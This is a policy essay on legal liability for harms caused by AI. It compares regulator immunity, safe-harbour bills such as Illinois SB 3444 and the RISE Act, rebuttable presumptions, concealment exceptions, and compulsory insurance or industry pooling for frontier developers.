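Victims who sued the regulator itself would rarely win. In the United States, the government is generally immune from lawsuits over officials' policy judgements, and most of the important powers in the AI bills involve judgement. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would allow but not require the commerce secretary to suspend a model. The under secretary, however, "shall review" every incident report that developers submit. If an official had never opened a report describing the flaw behind the hospital attack, the families would have a better argument, but they would still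 need a state negligence rule that would make a private person liable for the same failure.

English courts are also reluctant to hold public regulators liable. In *Philcox v Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that the aviation regulator owed no duty of care to an aircraft's owner when it certified the aircraft. The court reasoned in part that the regulator supervises owners to protect the public, and that owners are responsible for maintaining their own aircraft. A developer that blamed the regulator for accepting its bad plan would face the same objection.

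### Bills that trade compliance for protection

Some legislators have proposed protecting developers in exchange for disclosure or certification, without requiring an official's approval. California's SB 813, from 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate's appropriations committee that year.

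The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 and Congress has not passed, is narrower. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model and its design, explain its known limitations to professionals, and keep the information up to date. The bill would not protect them from liability for recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct. It would still let the families of the hospital patients sue, because no professional was using the agent to treat them.

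Under Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a developer would not be liable for catastrophic "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model at release.

A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Oddly, the developer's protection would begin only when the harm became catastrophic. If the hospital attack killed or seriously injured 99 patients, their families would only have to prove that the developer had been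 careless, but if it harmed 100, all the families would have to prove recklessness or intent.

The conditions were also easy to meet. The protocol had to contain only high-level summaries, including an "illustrative summary" of what the developer might do if a model crossed a danger threshold, and nobody had to judge whether it was adequate. A developer only had to follow the protocol before release, so it would keep the protection even if it later neglected the monitoring it had promised, as long as the neglect was not reckless.

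A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models. The models would not have to pass the tests. Voluntary government testing is not meant to be approval, but it would have given the developer much of the same legal benefit.

The bill did not pass. The Senate repeatedly extended the bill's deadline, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record. In July the state enacted its audit-based law.

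### Proposals to make suing easier

In October 2026 a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks.

Some Republicans also favour more liability. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a bill that would create a federal product liability framework for AI systems, according to Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). The bill would also change Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

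The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed inadequate liability and redress among the ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. It proposed a digital rights framework that would give people protections and remedies, in addition to the statutory duty to prevent harm. The 1974 model would leave enforcement of that duty to the regulator, so Parliament would have to add an explicit right to sue if it wanted victims to enforce it.

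### The case for and against a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a statutory protection from liability for companies that take specified steps. OpenAI supported SB 3444, and a spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, as Fortune (2026) reported. The strongest argument for a safe harbour is that a company can plan for a published list of requirements but can't predict what a jury will think of its safeguards five years later. A company that risks an enormous verdict might withhold a useful model. Jurors will also see the people the model hurt but not the people it helped, as Justice Scalia argued about medical devices.

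A safe harbour can also improve safety at a company that can't afford the full cost of a disaster, because losing the protection may be a bigger threat than a lawsuit. This works only if the plan is demanding and somebody checks that the company follows it, and SB 3444 met neither condition.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, told Fortune that the bill imposed "a very weak requirement" in return for "near total protection from liability". He called this "pretty indefensible" and thought the law should move in the opposite direction. Zephyr Teachout has objected that federal licensing could free companies from the law that binds everyone else. Her objection applies more strongly to this bill, because companies would not even need a licence.

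The broader objection is that any complete compliance defence removes a developer's reason to go beyond the plan. Under a bill like SB 3444, what a developer learned after releasing a model would matter little legally unless ignoring it was reckless.

Dean Ball saw merit in both positions in two proposals from 2025. His private governance plan would protect certified developers from claims over their customers' misuse. But his draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), combines transparency duties with an aim to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way to hold developers accountable. The difference may partly reflect what developers must do in return, since certification would require a private body to check that they meet a heightened standard of care, while transparency only requires disclosure.

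### Partial protection

A rebuttable presumption is a weaker form of protection. The court assumes that a developer with an accepted plan took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise. In an ordinary negligence case, this changes less than it seems to, because victims already have to prove carelessness. It matters more if the judge tells the jury about the presumption, or if the statute limits what can overcome it.

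An AI statute could copy the two routes that Texas allows, proof that the standard was inadequate or that information was withheld, and add a third, proof that the developer knew of a cheap and effective safeguard that the regulator hadn't considered. That would preserve some incentive to go beyond the plan, though it might also discourage developers from looking for such safeguards.

Another option is to remove the protection if the developer concealed something. If Boeing had enjoyed such protection, this exception would have helped the families of the 737 MAX victims, because Boeing did not give the FAA its test pilot's alarming result. But American law makes such exceptions difficult to use. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred state lawsuits based on fraud against the FDA, because policing that fraud was the agency's job.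 Federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether patients could use the fraud exception in Michigan's drug law when the FDA had not itself found any fraud. A federal AI law would need to let the court hearing the victims' case decide whether the developer had misled the regulator.

The victims would also need evidence, which often comes from employees. The Great American AI Act contained whistleblower protections, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act, which replaced it, has none. A concealment rule also would not cover a danger the developer failed to notice, such as the gap in Anthropic's classifier that went undetected for eleven months. To cover such dangers, the liability protection would have to depend on the developer continuing to search for them and reporting what it found.

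Compulsory insurance addresses a different problem, that a developer may be unable to pay damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes it, with the required cover depending on a model's dangerous capabilities. The paper also proposes letting juries award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, since nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the courts or bankrupts everyone responsible.

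Insurers may not be ready to cover AI developers' liability. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. $300 million is less than a third of the damage threshold for a critical harm in SB 3444. The following month, the newspaper reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Insurers base prices on past losses, and frontier AI has caused no catastrophes.

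The nuclear industry uses a shared pool to cover damages from large accidents. Suppose each of the five or so companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier had to carry $500 million of insurance, and all five had to share any further damages up to a total of $10 billion. After a disaster that reached the limit, each would owe $1.9 billion beyond the insurance. Companies in that tier have each spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so the payment would hurt but probably be affordable. The pool would also give each developer a financial reason to object when a rival cut its testing short, which neither a safe harbour nor an ordinary lawsuit provides.
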